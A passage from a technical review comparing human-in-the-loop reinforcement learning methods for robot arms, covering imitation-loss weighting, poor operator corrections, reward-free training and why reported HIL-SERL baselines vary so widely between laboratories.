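Luo and colleagues directly tested a fixed imitation term on cable routing, the longest of the ReF-HIL tasks. ReF-HIL normally has no imitation penalty inside its fence around human actions. The altered version penalized any distance from the reference action there, with the same weight as the reinforcement-learning loss. After about 70 minutes, the original succeeded in 90% of episodes without any takeovers. The altered version succeeded in 45% and still needed human control for 11% of its steps.

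Both versions learned at a similar pace at first, but their performance diverged later. Each ran only once, so the exact size of the gap means little. Surprisingly, the policy that supplied the reference actions reached 65% by itself in another run, well above the 45% of the agent that partly copied it. Perhaps averaging two workable movements produced one that was worse than either, but a bad run is an equally simple explanation.

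In the bell-pressing task, Mo and colleagues fixed the weight of their preference loss at 0.5 in every takeover state, and success fell from 100% to 76%. The learned weight also averaged close to 0.5, so the drop came from how the weight was distributed over states rather than from its overall size. In another version, the weight could fall where the agent often acted alone, but it no longer depended on the critic's comparison of the human's action with the agent's. This version also succeeded every time, though it took 3.0 seconds per press, compared with 2.4 for the full method. Information about where people had stopped intervening was apparently enough to reduce imitation in the right states.

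Imitation terms with a fixed weight look better in shorter tests. PACT's imitation loss for the actor has a constant weight of 0.2. When Liu and colleagues removed this loss on a block-insertion task, success after 30 minutes fell from 90% to 80%, and the share of steps under human control rose from 32.5% to 45%. Removing the correction to the critic's targets instead lowered success to 60%. They didn't report 30-minute results with both parts removed, which would have shown how much imitation adds to plain HIL-SERL.

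In *Res-HIL*, Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) cloned a policy from 20 demonstrations, froze it, and used a hybrid loss to train a second network that adds a correction to each of the policy's actions. If the frozen policy would move the gripper by 2 mm and the human moves it by 5 mm, the second network's imitation target is the 3 mm difference. The reward includes a version of RLIF's penalty that is spread over several steps before a takeover and is strongest on the last step, which should suit operators who react late.

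After ten minutes of training, Res-HIL beat HIL-SERL on all five tasks, which included inserting pegs and routing a cable round an obstacle. Much of this lead may come from Res-HIL starting with a working policy, while HIL-SERL had to learn the whole task. But Iavorskaia and colleagues also found in an ablation that directly imitating the human's correction was critical to performance, while the takeover penalty mainly made training more efficient. They trained each method three times and tested every policy from the same 50 starting positions, which is more repetition than most of these trials had. Success rates at any given point differed by at most four percentage points between repeats.

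Over a longer run, a biased operator could cause more trouble for Res-HIL than for a simple hybrid. If the operator always tilts the memory card by 10 degrees, the frozen policy will have learned the same tilt from the demonstrations. One loss term then pulls the robot towards the frozen policy, and another pulls it towards the human's action. If each term has a quarter of the weight of the penalty for error, the robot ends up with a tilt of 3.3 degrees, compared with 2 degrees for a single imitation term of the same weight.

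Imitation with a fixed weight helped after 10 and 30 minutes in the Res-HIL and PACT trials, and hurt after about 70 minutes in the ReF-HIL trial. In SiLRI's constant-weight version, it first helped and then hurt within one run. These results all fit a critic that starts out worse than the operator and later surpasses the operator. If that is right, reducing the weight during training would keep most of the benefit. But the tasks and losses differ so much that training time may not be the cause of the pattern.

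### Corrections that only retreat

Mo and colleagues came closest to a controlled test of poor corrections. Their operators normally steered the robot back to a state close to the desired path. In a second version of the sand-bag task, the operators instead moved the robot away from danger at every takeover, whether or not this helped with the task, as a nervous operator might.

SiLRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's fell from 68% to 52%. During training, SiLRI's success rate stayed low for a long time, rose sharply, and later declined, while OHP-RL's improved more steadily.

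If the operator backs away in much the same direction each time, the retreats introduce a consistent bias, and SiLRI keeps the policy close to that movement when the robot should be picking up the bag. OHP-RL's gate can weaken the imitation once the critic assigns a higher value to the policy's own action, which would explain the smaller drop. But a loss of 16 points suggests that the retreats still had some influence.

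Mo and colleagues didn't run HIL-SERL with these corrections. In principle, a policy trained with a uniform update would learn that retreating keeps the bag where it is and brings no reward. But it would also lose the examples of success that good takeovers provide, so it could easily do worse. HIL-SERL scored only 16% even with the good corrections, so a further drop would have been hard to measure.

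### Training without a task reward

The same trials included HACO, which ignores the task reward, and a modified PVP. HACO succeeded in at most 6% of trials on any task. The modified PVP pressed the bell every time but succeeded in only 32% of trials with the ball and 34% with the sand bag. Mo and colleagues suggest that ignoring the reward doesn't work when the only reward is for completing the task.

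PVP4Real, the later version of PVP by Peng, Liu and Zhou, trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot within 15 minutes without any task reward, so not every robot needs one. On a mobile robot, the human's steering may convey most of what the task requires. When an arm handles a soft bag, it is much less obvious which movement will work, so the learner gets more information from the outcome. PVP4Real also assumes that the human's corrections are good, so its speed is evidence only about learning from good corrections. RLIF was robust to weak operators in simulation, but Zhao and colleagues describe its real-world tasks as simple, so that robustness still needs to be tested on a hard task with real people.

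### Faster than HIL-SERL, but for which reason?

Liu and colleagues compared PACT with HIL-SERL on five tasks and raised average success from 58.0% to 82.5%.

| Task | HIL-SERL's success | PACT's success | HIL-SERL's training time | PACT's training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a toaster handle | 85% | 95% | 23 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Insert a block | 73% | 90% | 52 minutes | 30 minutes |
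| Pick up a toy banana | 67% | 95% | 75 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Pick and place | 55% | 70% | 111 minutes | 95 minutes |
| Move a part between pegs | 10% | 62.5% | 143 minutes | 122 minutes |

The last task contributes over 40% of the total gain, but without it the average would still rise from 70% to 87.5%. Humans also controlled a smaller share of steps with PACT, 32.3% compared with 47.1%, so more human help doesn't explain the improvement. But PACT changes both the critic and the actor, and the insertion ablation suggests that the critic mattered more, so the comparison is only weak evidence for imitation. The paper doesn't give the number of test trials or repeated runs behind these percentages.

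Wang and Wang report an even larger gain. On a real USB task, a version of Max-Q selective imitation that outputs several actions at once reached 99% success after 30 minutes, while HIL-SERL needed about five hours to reach 100%. A version that outputs one action at a time reached 96% after an hour. Outputting several actions at once may therefore account for part of the advantage, but even the single-action version was about five times as fast as HIL-SERL. Because the relevant ablations are missing, it is unclear how much of that speedup came from imitation.

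The success rates for the six methods on the real robot were 100%, 96%, 99%, 96%, 30% and 90%, exactly the same as in the paper's simulated peg task. A copying error seems more likely than a coincidence. Wang and Wang also report the best checkpoint for each method, which favours lucky evaluations. The claimed tenfold speed-up is therefore doubtful until someone repeats the experiment.

### One method with scores from 0% to 100%

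HIL-SERL has become the standard baseline, so many papers report results for it, and those results vary widely. The table gives average success rates without human help, weighting every task equally.

| New method in the trials | Tasks | HIL-SERL | HG-DAgger | SiLRI | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLRI | 4 | 42% | 72% | 88% | 88% |
| OHP-RL | 3 | 50% | 34% | 71% | 79% |
| ReF-HIL | 5 | 5% | 42% | 20% | 96% |
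| PACT | 5 | 58% | not tested | not tested | 82.5% |
| Max-Q selective imitation | 1 | 100% | not tested | not tested | 99% |

SiLRI averaged 88% in its own trials and 20% in ReF-HIL's. ReF-HIL's harder tasks explain some of the gap, but the methods also rank differently in the two sets of trials.

Training time explains part of the variation in HIL-SERL's results. Its developers usually trained it for 1 to 2.5 hours, while Zhao and colleagues stopped after 40 to 65 minutes. A method that needs five hours can look useless after one. That matters if robot time is expensive, but it shouldn't count as evidence that the method never learns. More time isn't always enough, though, since HIL-SERL succeeded in 10% of trials on Liu and colleagues' hardest task after well over two hours of training.

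The reward classifier affects only the methods that learn from reward. Zhao and colleagues warn that a classifier with 95% precision on recorded data can still make many mistakes once the robot is running. Their operator corrected wrong labels with a foot pedal during training, and the system retrained the classifier each time. A laboratory that corrected labels less carefully would handicap HIL-SERL but not HG-DAgger. Mo and colleagues found that robots learned better when success was easy to recognise in the camera images. This could be one reason HIL-SERL did so well with the bell and so badly with the sand bag, although the bag was also harder to handle.

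Trials also differ in when operators take over. Zhao and colleagues told operators to complete the first three to five episodes themselves, and then to leave the robot alone after a serious deviation until the episode timed out. Operators were to step in only after the same deviation had happened twice in the same place, and to do so earlier than before. After five failures in a row, they were to demonstrate the whole task again. Zhao and colleagues designed this procedure partly because HIL-SERL and ConRFT learn badly when people interrupt too often. Operators in the Res-HIL trials instead stepped in whenever failure or damage seemed likely, which gives an agent fewer chances to learn from its own mistakes. In simulations by Teegavarapu and colleagues, changing the takeover rule was enough to reverse the ranking of HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger, so two laboratories could disagree about which method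 is better solely because their takeover rules differ.

Researchers develop a new method on their own robot and tasks, then run older methods under the conditions they chose for the new one. Zhao and colleagues gave HIL-SERL, HG-DAgger and SiLRI the same networks and settings, and Luo and colleagues adapted the public code for all three methods to their robot. Both approaches are reasonable, but identical settings don't guarantee that each method performs at its best. HIL-SERL worked in 2024 partly because the workspace was tight, and someone applying it to a larger task would probably narrow the workspace again or divide the task into stages.
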